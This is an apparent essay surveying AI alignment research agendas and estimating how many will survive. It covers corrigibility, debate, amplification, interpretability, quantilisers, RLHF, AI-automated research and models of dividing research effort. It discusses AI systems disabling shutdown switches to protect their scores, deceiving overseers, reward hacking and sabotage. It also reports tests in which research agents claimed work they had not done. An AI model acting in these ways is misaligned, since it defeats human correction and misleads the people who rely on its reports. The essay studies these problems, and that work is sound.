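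Burden (2023) explains in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* why corrigibility is harder than it sounds for a system that maximises a numerical score. If finishing its task is worth 10 points and being switched off is worth 2, the system has a reason to disable the switch. If being switched off is worth 12, it has a reason to make people press the switch. Designers could make the system indifferent by setting the value of shutdown equal to the score it expected to get otherwise. But the system could then take large risks and get itself switched off whenever they went badly.

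The agenda's clearest product is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This guarantee is a theorem, but developers do not use the method to train AI systems.

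In 2020, Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work (quoted in MIRI, 2024). People often misstate this verdict, which was about an engineering-heavy programme separate from MIRI's agent foundations work. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

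By the end of 2024, MIRI was concentrating on policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) wrote in another update that alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". This judgement is about speed and depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, so it does not imply that the ideas were wrong. Carnot's theory of engines, for example, would also have looked hopeless to anyone who needed a finished science of heat by 1830.

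Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote to the strategy update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. One reader replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had started from similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether.

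Arb Research lists ten pieces of work on agent foundations for 2025 and has separate entries for corrigibility, which nobody has solved. In one of the corrigibility papers, *Serious Flaws in CAST*, Max Harms criticizes CAST, his own plan to make corrigibility a system's only goal.

### Supervising systems that people cannot check

Three proposals from 2018 dealt with a harder version of the oversight problem, in which an AI system's work is too difficult for people to judge.

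In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater gives the result of a 1,024-step calculation, and the other says it is wrong. The second asks for the halfway result, says which half contains the mistake, and repeats the process on that half. After ten rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it. Real arguments rarely divide so neatly, and a dishonest debater may be able to break a false claim into so many plausible parts that nobody can find the bad one. Geoffrey Irving, one of debate's inventors, and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a new version in 2025 that tries to deal with this problem.

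Paul Christiano developed amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the combined answer, and repeat the process with the new assistant. If each question is split into five parts, the assistant trained after four rounds imitates the result of splitting the original question into 625 smaller ones. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part of alignment in the interactions between the copies.

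In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, people first judge a system's outputs. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and use its predictions as the reward for training an assistant. The assistant then helps people judge harder work, which produces a better reward model, and the process repeats.

Of the three agendas, debate has the strongest case for still being active. Arb Research lists six pieces of work on it for 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute has studied how it might support a formal argument that a system is safe. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, calls debate the only one of these approaches with substantive theoretical results, but says he has not yet seen a significant insight in them. He also knows of only two attempts at more principled research of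 this kind at OpenAI, neither of which went very far.

Recursive reward modelling may continue under other names. Leike now leads a team at Anthropic, which uses AI systems extensively to test and judge other AI systems. However, Ngo thinks Anthropic does this too haphazardly to know reliably whether its models are deceiving it. The original plan kept human judgement in charge at every stage, and nobody has shown that current practice does.

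### Hubinger's eleven proposals

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. The list is less varied than its length suggests. Five of the proposals are versions of amplification, and two others use debate and recursive reward modelling. Four were new to the lists:

- Raise AI agents in a simulated world with many other agents, as evolution did with humans, and inspect their internal workings for signs of bad goals.
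- Microscope AI: train a network to predict data, never let it act, and extract what it has learned by studying its insides.
- STEM AI: train a system only on science, mathematics and engineering, so that it learns as little as possible about people.
- Narrow reward modelling: use people's judgements to train a system for one limited kind of task, and inspect its workings.

The first proposal has no obvious successor. Ngo recalls that a DeepMind team was building a virtual world called Gaia in which agents would hunt and eat each other, but does not think anything came of it. That team was trying to create intelligence, not to test Hubinger's proposal.

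STEM AI has also lost influence, because developers now train general models on text about everything, including people. The most similar proposal is Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own. Microscope AI has had at least one partial success, in which researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had taught itself to play, and used them to teach grandmasters.

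Several of Hubinger's proposals depend on tools for seeing what a network is doing. For some years the most popular candidate was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity x as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern that ideally stands for one concept, such as "Paris" or "a bug in the code". Each f is how strongly that concept is present, and nearly all the f values are zero for any particular input.

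In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team had tested whether they helped detect harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which looks for one direction in the model's activity, did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

One team's decision does not settle the matter, since Arb Research lists 44 pieces of work on sparse autoencoders and related methods for the same year, more than for almost any other agenda. Some of these papers are critical, including one which found that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. This casts doubt on the idea that the features are the model's real concepts. Another paper found that sparse autoencoders are good for steering a model's behaviour if one selects the right features. They may well survive as a way of generating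 ideas about a model, even if they do not reveal the basic units of its thought.

### Ideas that researchers say the field has dropped

Some alignment researchers have named impact measures, microscope AI, STEM AI, quantilisers and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as ideas the field has roughly abandoned. Others have disputed parts of this list. One objection was that sophisticated oversight methods such as amplification and debate are better described as very hard to get working than as abandoned.

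Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as partners working toward what the person wants, though only the person knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose the robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −20 to the person. Acting is worth −5 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets the person decide, the person allows the action only when it is worth +10, so the average is half of 10, or 5.

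The argument fails if the robot is wrongly certain that the action is good, because it then gains nothing by asking. One participant called the approach basically right but hard to protect against such mistakes, and agreed that the field had largely abandoned it. "Largely abandoned" seems too strong, since Arb Research has an entry for the approach under the name "assistance games", including a 2025 paper on solving such games at a larger scale.

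### Is the KL penalty a quantiliser?

Developers may have adopted one alignment idea, the quantiliser, without meaning to. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers at MIRI around 2015 as a way to avoid extreme behaviour. A system that always picks the highest-scoring action will exploit any error in the scoring. A quantiliser starts from a base policy, which assigns probabilities to actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a person would take. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top-scoring ones that together make up a share q of the probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the base policy's probabilities.

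With q = 10%, no action can become more than ten times as likely as before. In general the limit is 1/q, however wrong the scores are, so the expected harm from an action can't rise by more than that factor either.

Developers of language models often use a different restraint, the KL penalty. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training maximises

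average reward − β × Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

where π₀(a) is the probability of action a under the base policy, π(a) is its new probability, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy multiplies each original probability by e^(r(a)/β), where r(a) is the action's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Both methods start from a trusted set of probabilities and limit how far optimisation can move them. One participant in the discussion therefore argued that the field had ended up doing quantilisation by accident. But the two methods can behave very differently. Suppose the base policy chooses action A 99% of the time and action B 1% of the time, with rewards of 0 and 5, and β is 1. The KL penalty gives B a probability of

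0.01e⁵/(0.99 + 0.01e⁵) ≈ 0.60

A 10% quantiliser would choose B only 10% of the time. If a scoring error raised B's reward to 10, the KL optimum would choose it 99.6% of the time, while the quantiliser would stay at 10%.

A KL penalty can offer a similar guarantee if the designer caps the reward. When rewards differ by at most 5 and β is 1, no action can become more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely. Matching the quantiliser's limit of ten would require a β of about 2.2, which would lower B's probability to about 9%. But developers do not normally choose β this way. They use the penalty mainly because outputs tend to turn into nonsense without it.

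Developers can also train in stages and measure the penalty from the end of the previous stage. In the example, a second stage would raise B from 60% to 99.6%. The participant who saw the resemblance also made this point, but repeated quantilisation has the same weakness. After the first round, B makes up 10% of the new base policy, so a second 10% quantiliser would choose only B.

No documented line of influence connects quantilisers to the KL penalty. Natasha Jaques and colleagues were already using such a penalty in 2017 to train a network that composed melodies, and the penalty came from an older branch of control theory. Any credit quantilisers eventually get for current practice should be as an idea that others reached independently.

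Myopia, the idea of giving a system no reason to plan far ahead, may have been adopted by accident. Rewarding a model after each reply has roughly this effect, though training this way is also convenient. Google DeepMind has since used myopia deliberately. In its 2025 method, MONA, a system optimises only its next step, and an overseer's approval accounts for longer-term effects. This is meant to stop the system from learning reward hacks that take several steps.

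### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of an alignment method that became standard. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others published an influential version in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later applied it to language models, and most large AI companies now use it or something derived from it to turn raw models into products. Some of the feedback comes from other AI systems. Many of the same people were involved throughout, so the method's history is unusually easy to trace.

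Ngo thinks this success mainly advanced AI's capabilities. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified the work as a first step towards better oversight methods, but "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". The method instead helped turn language models into products. Ngo traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, an OpenAI project whose leader had presented it as alignment research because a model that can look things up might be more honest. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has said that one needed human feedback "to build a real chatbot". ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into the field.

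Christiano has argued that training on human feedback mattered less than this suggests, and that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a similar effect. Ngo replies by citing OpenAI's finding that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. He interprets the paper to mean that the larger model had already been trained on good examples. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, told him that the comparison probably flatters the smaller model, because it had learned to please the same group of people who judged it. The finding shows that feedback made models more appealing, but it doesn't show how much later a successful chatbot would have appeared without it.

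Christiano also argued that holding back could have been dangerous, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. Ngo finds this kind of argument too convenient. Researchers used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and more public attention, and if all of these increase, little remains to slow progress down later. Neither side can test what would have happened otherwise, but Ngo is right that an argument that supports nearly any acceleration can't show that a particular one was wise.

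Most of the early replies to Ngo's essay were about incentives. One researcher recalled that in early 2023 their group had seen easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. The group chose not to pursue these ideas, got almost no credit for this, and then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Others have objected that improving capabilities was easier than solving alignment, so the imbalance between the two does not prove that anyone chose badly. Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, but he objects that people who achieved the opposite of their stated aim have not had to account for it.

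Capabilities and alignment are also hard to separate in work on human feedback, because a model that follows instructions is both more useful and better aligned. Human feedback has therefore made progress on alignment for models whose work people can check. Its inventors said they developed it to find a way of supervising systems whose work people can't check, and whether it will lead to one is still unknown.

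### Scoring the agendas

All thirteen listed agendas are undecided. A more generous scorer could count safe exploration and distributional shift as core survivors, because both are now standard topics in machine learning, but researchers were already studying both before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed them in 2016. Counting every entry separately would give twenty agendas, six of them versions of amplification.

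Learning from human feedback survives as core because AI developers have made it part of their routine practice, as physicists did with Landauer's result on the minimum energy needed to erase information. The closest entry on the lists is Hubinger's narrow reward modelling, but developers apply human feedback to general-purpose models and seldom rely on inspecting how those models work internally. Learning from human feedback is therefore counted separately in the last row of the table.

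| Agenda | Date | Status by late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 2016 | Little work on impact measures, the main proposed answer | Undecided |
| Reward hacking | 2016 | Very active | Undecided |
| Scalable oversight | 2016 | Active, but without an accepted method | Undecided |
| Safe exploration | 2016 | Active within machine learning | Undecided |
| Distributional shift | 2016 | Active within machine learning | Undecided |
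| Agent foundations (MIRI) | 2014 | Active on a small scale; no longer MIRI's main work | Undecided |
| Debate (Irving, Christiano, Amodei) | 2018 | Active, mostly as theory and small experiments | Undecided |
| Amplification (Christiano) | 2018 | Little work under this name | Undecided |
| Recursive reward modelling (Leike) | 2018 | Little work under this name, but AI systems often help to judge others | Undecided |
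| Agents raised in a simulated world | 2020 | No obvious successor | Undecided |
| Microscope AI | 2020 | A few related results, such as the chess concepts | Undecided |
| STEM AI | 2020 | Developers favour general models | Undecided |
| Narrow reward modelling | 2020 | Developers use the method, but not the restriction to narrow tasks | Undecided |
| Learning from human feedback (not a separate entry on the lists) | 2017 | Ordinary practice at most large AI companies | Survived as core in AI development, with clear descent |

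## Does the historical record apply to AI alignment?

Nearly all of alignment's early research agendas are undecided, so any estimate of how many will last has to come from older fields. Some researchers think the comparison is unfair because at least part of alignment already has a paradigm. Alignment also differs from the study of heat or heredity in ways that could raise or lower its agendas' survival rate.

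### Does interpretability already have a paradigm?

Lee Sharkey argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that mechanistic interpretability has had a paradigm from the start. This branch of alignment tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. In Sharkey's view, it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things, and that one representation can be spread across many neurons. They also disabled parts of a brain to learn what they do, as interpretability researchers now do with parts of a model. The best-known results are also similar. In 2005 neuroscientists described a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 interpretability researchers described an artificial one that responded to Donald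 Trump.

Sharkey sees two "waves", or smaller paradigms, within this one. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers mostly looked for structure in individual neurons, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with a study of superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts if each concept is a different pattern of activity above or below the average:

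A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The test for a concept multiplies the current activity by the concept's pattern, neuron by neuron, and adds the results. When the network represents A, the test gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so the concepts are easy to tell apart even though the first neuron responds to all three. If all three are present at once, their patterns cancel out and the test fails.

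Sparse autoencoders were the second wave's main tool for finding such patterns. Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025, especially after Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders and got disappointing results. Researchers still have no satisfactory definition of the "features" that autoencoders are supposed to find, and larger autoencoders tend to split one feature into several. Sharkey suggests splitting up a network's weights instead of its activity, but says this approach is not yet a third wave.

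Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that this proposal sounded much like the second wave with weights in place of activity. He also suspected people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often just mean it has no good paradigm, and asked what practical difference the label makes. Sharkey was not sure it makes much difference. He had already conceded that the label is subjective and that interpretability could well count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

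The commenter TsviBT wanted to keep a word for fields that have no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter, because such fields may need a different approach to research and recruitment. Daniel Tan replied that "lacks good paradigms" is clear enough. Tan had earlier argued that the field lacks good paradigms by rating three candidates on how well they fit the evidence, how widely they apply and how much further work they support. Tan rated a mathematical description of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, the highest, but thought it too detailed to answer the important questions. Similarly, a complete account of an organism's chemistry would not show whether the organism has goals.

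The four disagree mostly about words, since none is satisfied with the current concepts. But the label affects which older field is the best comparison. If interpretability has a paradigm that can't yet explain its main subject, it resembles superconductivity, which physicists failed to explain for thirty years after they had quantum mechanics. Superconductivity had the lowest core survival rate of the six fields, but this is partly because Schmalian was looking for failures. The comparison is therefore a reason for caution, not a new estimate. Sharkey's argument also doesn't cover debate or agent foundations, which owe little to neuroscience.

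### Systems that change while people study them

Peas still inherited their colours in 1900 as they had when Mendel studied them in 1865, but AI companies regularly replace the models that alignment researchers study. Agendas tied to one kind of model are therefore less likely to survive. A method for reading a transformer's internal activity could become useless if developers switched to another design, even if all its findings were correct. Agendas that assume little about the system are more likely to last. Carnot's theorem outlasted the steam engines of 1824 because it applies to every heat engine.

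Researchers can read every weight in a network, copy the network and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain. Bad ideas should therefore fail sooner. But Shai argues that if such easy experiments have produced so little understanding, this is weak evidence that the framework is wrong. Developers could also design a model to suit a promising method, an option that scientists studying heat never had. That would help some agendas survive, but only if the redesigned models were competitive.

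### A working solution instead of an explanation

Alignment researchers mainly need AI systems that behave well, whereas physicists studying heat wanted to know what it is. A method can improve an AI system's behavior before anyone understands why it works. Practical methods are therefore more likely to survive, because developers adopt whatever is useful, as they did with human feedback. But survival is also weaker evidence that an agenda was right, since a training method can become routine by working on today's models and still fail on more capable ones. A correct theory may also have no effect on practice if nobody needs it, which could happen to logical induction.

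The size of this effect depends on what kind of problem alignment is. Some researchers compare it to medicine or computer chess, where many small improvements add up and mostly stay useful. Others reply that those fields solved their central problems long ago, and that work done before a central solution rarely carries over to it. The older cases partly support both views. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound remained in use after caloric theory was abandoned, but most proposed mechanisms for superconductivity did not survive.

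### Is there enough time?

Many alignment researchers want a solution before AI systems become much more capable than people, which the systems may do soon. One commenter estimates that intellectually demanding fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, and knows of no case where anyone sped up the process. Counting from MIRI's 2014 agenda, alignment would mature between 2044 and 2054. The estimate is only an impression, though, and the older fields varied far more. Logicians settled on a definition of computability within about a decade, while physicists took more than eighty years to get from Black's work on heat to Clausius's.

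A deadline lowers the rate of useful survival, especially for ideas that researchers neglect at first. Three of the 21 core survivors in the case tables were revivals: the kinetic theory of gases, Mendel's factors and neural networks. Without them, the core share falls from 42% to 36%. A short deadline would also exclude slower successes such as biometry. People in a hurry may also settle on the best method available and call it a consensus. More of the current agendas would then appear to survive, including some that might not deserve to.

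### Companies that fund research on their own products

AI companies pay for much of the research on whether their own products are safe. This probably raises the survival rate of agendas that also improve those products and lowers it for the rest. A company has an obvious reason to fund a method that makes its chatbot more helpful, but not one whose main result might be that a model is unsafe to sell. Public money, such as the fund that UK AISI created, only partly makes up for this.

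Commercial support doesn't guarantee survival. Companies invested heavily in expert systems in the 1980s, and AI researchers still abandoned them. But a few large companies now decide how the leading models are trained, so they can make a method ordinary practice without persuading the wider field.

### What happens when AI does the research?

The newest difference is that AI systems now do some of the research. In mathematics this change has been extremely fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

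*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. About 63% of these results were full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. A computer had completely checked 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and fourteen others had needed repairs.

Mathematicians could find these errors quickly because they agree on what counts as a proof. But a proof joins a field's consensus only after people absorb it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the ideas in the 372 papers to have many uses if mathematicians come to understand them, unless they leave that work to AI as well.

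Success in mathematics may not carry over to less orderly subjects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. All three contributed to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a test that gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results.

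The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had come up with research directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Stronger models have also come out since.

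More recent tests found similar problems. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-up papers on research problems chosen by scientists at American national laboratories. None met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. The research problems came from established subjects such as plasma physics, so agents can struggle even where a paradigm exists. A clear measure of success is not always enough either. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement.

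*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and that people judge badly. Researchers can't safely test a very capable system by releasing it to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply about the system's behaviour elsewhere. An AI system trained to win people's approval may make exactly the mistakes that they fail to notice. Physics usually recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them, but in alignment an error might be discovered only after a company has released a dangerous system.

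Adding more studies may not help much, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The design effect used earlier for research fields gives a sense of scale. If the errors in 100 AI-written studies had a correlation of 0.3, the studies would be worth only

100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3

independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, does report that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. A field that relied on them might have fewer distinct agendas to choose from.

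The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic project. Teams of five AI agents tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and reward hacking. For each benchmark, they scored a method by

share of gap closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline)

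and combined the shares by multiplying them and taking the appropriate root. With two benchmarks, shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4, and a method that fails to improve one of them scores zero overall. This discourages agents from concentrating on the easiest test.

The agents' top methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven behaviours where people competed. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. The comparison favours the agents, since the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning AI method was the best of about 150. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers received $150.

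Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had benchmarks, so their results are compatible with the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. Both suggest that AI-driven research will most help agendas with a measurable target. Agendas that depend on theorems, such as the theoretical work on debate, should benefit too. A larger share of these agendas may therefore survive. Agendas whose researchers are still working out what to measure could lose money and people to them, even if the ideas behind the losing agendas are right.

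This advantage may not last. As djbinder recalls, only a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently, and AI may improve at open-ended research just as quickly. But somebody would still have to recognise the improvement, and Bowkis and colleagues say that people are bad at supervising some tasks, including deciding which research directions are worth pursuing.

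## How should alignment money and people be divided among agendas?

Most people who work on alignment train or test current models, while a typical theoretical agenda has ten people or fewer. Neither history nor philosophers' formal models of divided research effort gives the right proportions. But both suggest keeping some people on agendas that look second best, especially if those agendas depend on different assumptions from the leading ones.

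The most complete staffing figures come from Arb Research, which estimated how many full-time workers each agenda had in the year to November 2025. The largest agenda was iterative alignment, which involves repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs, for example by training it on human feedback.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | More than 500 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100 to 200 |
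| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 50 to 100 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 10 to 100 |
| AI control (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it) | 5 to 50 |
| Scientist AI | 1 to 10 |
| Natural abstractions (a theory of which concepts different minds will share) | 1 to 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 |

The eight theoretical agendas with estimates have between 14 and 73 people in total. Iterative alignment has about seven times as many people as even the higher figure. These numbers are rough, since the compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and some people work on several agendas. Agent foundations has no estimate.

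Figures for money are harder to find. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, an average of just under $2 million each. UK AISI's fund adds at least £27 million. AI companies pay for most of the work on iterative alignment, although safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five leading companies Arb Research examined. The field is growing by about 20% a year, a rate that doubles it in roughly four years. Funders could therefore change the balance among agendas mainly by influencing which ones newcomers join, without asking anyone to switch.

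### Why some researchers should use the less promising method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They could study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agreed that X-rays were more likely to work, so every chemist chose them and nobody tried the method that would have succeeded. A sensible planner would assign each additional researcher to the method where that person most increases the community's chance of success.

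To see how this works, suppose that n researchers using a method have a chance of success of

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. If at most one of two methods can work, their chances simply add up. With N researchers in total, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

For example, suppose there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the two methods have a 40% and a 20% chance of success with unlimited effort. The best division puts 57 people on the better method and 43 on the other, for a 55% chance of success. Putting everyone on the better method gives only 40%. But a community of fewer than about 14 researchers should put them all on the better method, because each additional researcher still adds more there than on the other.

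By the same reasoning, another person may add little to a crowded agenda. If the first 100 people achieve half of what a method can deliver, and each further 100 achieve half of what remains, the 501st person adds 1/32 as much as the first. Iterative alignment is a collection of methods, so its returns probably fall more slowly than this. But companies already employ hundreds of people on it, so the agenda's overall promise is not enough reason for a charity to fund one more.

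This argument weakens if an agenda needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considered methods whose returns start slowly, speed up and then level off. If such a method reaches its full potential at 40 people, four people achieve about 3% of that potential under his formula, compared with 18% on the earlier curve. Carnot worked out his theory of engines almost alone, but neural networks needed large amounts of data and computing power before they beat other methods. A theoretical agenda with three people could therefore be good value or nearly useless, depending on which of these it resembles.

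Deadlines matter too. Kitcher compared two incompatible theories with probabilities q₁ and q₂ of being true, and worked out when dividing the researchers is better than putting them all on the likelier theory:

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

Here p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems if enough people work on it. Putting everyone on the true theory has a value of u₁, putting everyone on the false one has a value of −u₁, and settling the question after dividing the work has a value of u₂. When p is one half and u₁ is 100, and the two theories have a 60% and a 40% chance of being true, dividing the work is better if u₂ is above 40. If the chances are instead 80% and 20%, u₂ would have to exceed 120, which is impossible because dividing the work is worth less than putting everyone on the true theory. A short deadline lowers u₂, since an answer that arrives too late is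 worth little, so people who expect dangerous AI soon have a reason to concentrate on one theory.

These formulas need probabilities that nobody in an unsettled field can supply with confidence. Kitcher admits that this is an idealisation, but thinks scientists can at least often tell when a method has too many or too few people. He also asks whether ordinary ambition might divide researchers sensibly without a planner. If the chemists mainly want a prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive, because each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. In the example with 100 researchers, they would settle at 72 and 28, with a 54% chance of success, which is almost as good as the planner's result.

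Alignment researchers may not have this incentive, because they can get good jobs without solving alignment. *Science advances one funeral at a time* reports a poll of researchers who tended towards established areas that offer safer careers, though most doubted that such approaches would solve the core problems in time. This is weak evidence, because the post gives no figures and was also meant to recruit people for unconventional projects, but the incentive it describes is real.

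### Should researchers hear less about each other's results?

Another way to preserve variety is to let information spread slowly. Zollman (2007) models researchers choosing between an established treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. The researchers don't know whether the new treatment's success rate is 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, they use the treatment they think is better, report the results to their contacts, and update their beliefs using Bayes' rule.

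If everyone sees every result, a run of unlucky early results can persuade the whole group to return to the old treatment. Nobody then tests the new one, so the group never discovers its mistake. If each researcher hears only from two neighbours, someone is more likely to go on testing it. So the less connected groups were right more often, though they took longer.

*How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) describes a possible real-world case of a field abandoning a line of research too early. In 1954 an influential but flawed study convinced medical researchers that bacteria cannot live in the stomach. They settled on acid as the cause of ulcers and did not reconsider bacteria until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall's work in the 1980s. If fewer people had known about the 1954 study, some might have kept looking for bacteria.

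However, slow communication helps less when the difference between treatments is larger or the group is bigger. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points once the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference between treatments, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The sparse group was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

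Slow communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Some theoretical agendas in alignment may meet these conditions, but Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to hide data when it is scarce. They prefer higher standards of evidence and stubborn or exploratory researchers who keep testing both options. In a related model, the sparsely connected group did better than the fully connected one when researchers tried the apparently worse option 5% of the time, but the fully connected group did better when they tried it 35% of the time. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon similarly found that a mixture of mavericks and followers is ideal in many kinds of research.

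For alignment, this means researchers should share their results widely but work on different things. But Wu and O'Connor warn that if people change their minds too slowly, a useful disagreement can become permanent, and some of them will go on using a bad theory indefinitely.

### Ten agendas and one shared assumption

Suppose a funder supports ten agendas that each have a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

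1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Now suppose that all ten assume future AI systems will resemble current ones, and that this is true with a probability of one half. If it is true, each agenda has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false they all fail. Each agenda's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to

0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 45%

If agendas all depend on an assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one survives can never exceed 50%, however many are added. Seven independent agendas have a 52% chance between them, so they are better than any number that share the assumption.

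Dividing the ten agendas between two independent assumptions, each with a probability of one half, raises the chance that at least one agenda survives from 45% to 56%. If the two assumptions contradict each other and one of them must be true, the chance rises to 67%, slightly more than for ten independent agendas. A funder who can't decide between two opposed views of AI can therefore gain a lot by backing both.

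The survival rates from older fields can replace the 10%. They were about one in five in the lists people drew up at the time, with a range down to about 5%, and about two in five in the main case tables.

| Each agenda's chance | Ten independent agendas | Ten agendas that share an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 33% |
| 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 20% | 89% | 50% |
| 40% | 99% | 50% |

The shared assumption matters more as the agendas become more promising. If each agenda has a 5% chance of success, the shared assumption lowers the chance that at least one succeeds by seven percentage points, but if each has a 40% chance, it lowers it by almost half. Diversity of assumptions is therefore worth more than the number of agendas, unless nearly all of the agendas are very unlikely to succeed.

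None of these figures is the chance of solving alignment, because an agenda can survive without being enough to solve it. Training on human feedback may turn out to be an example.

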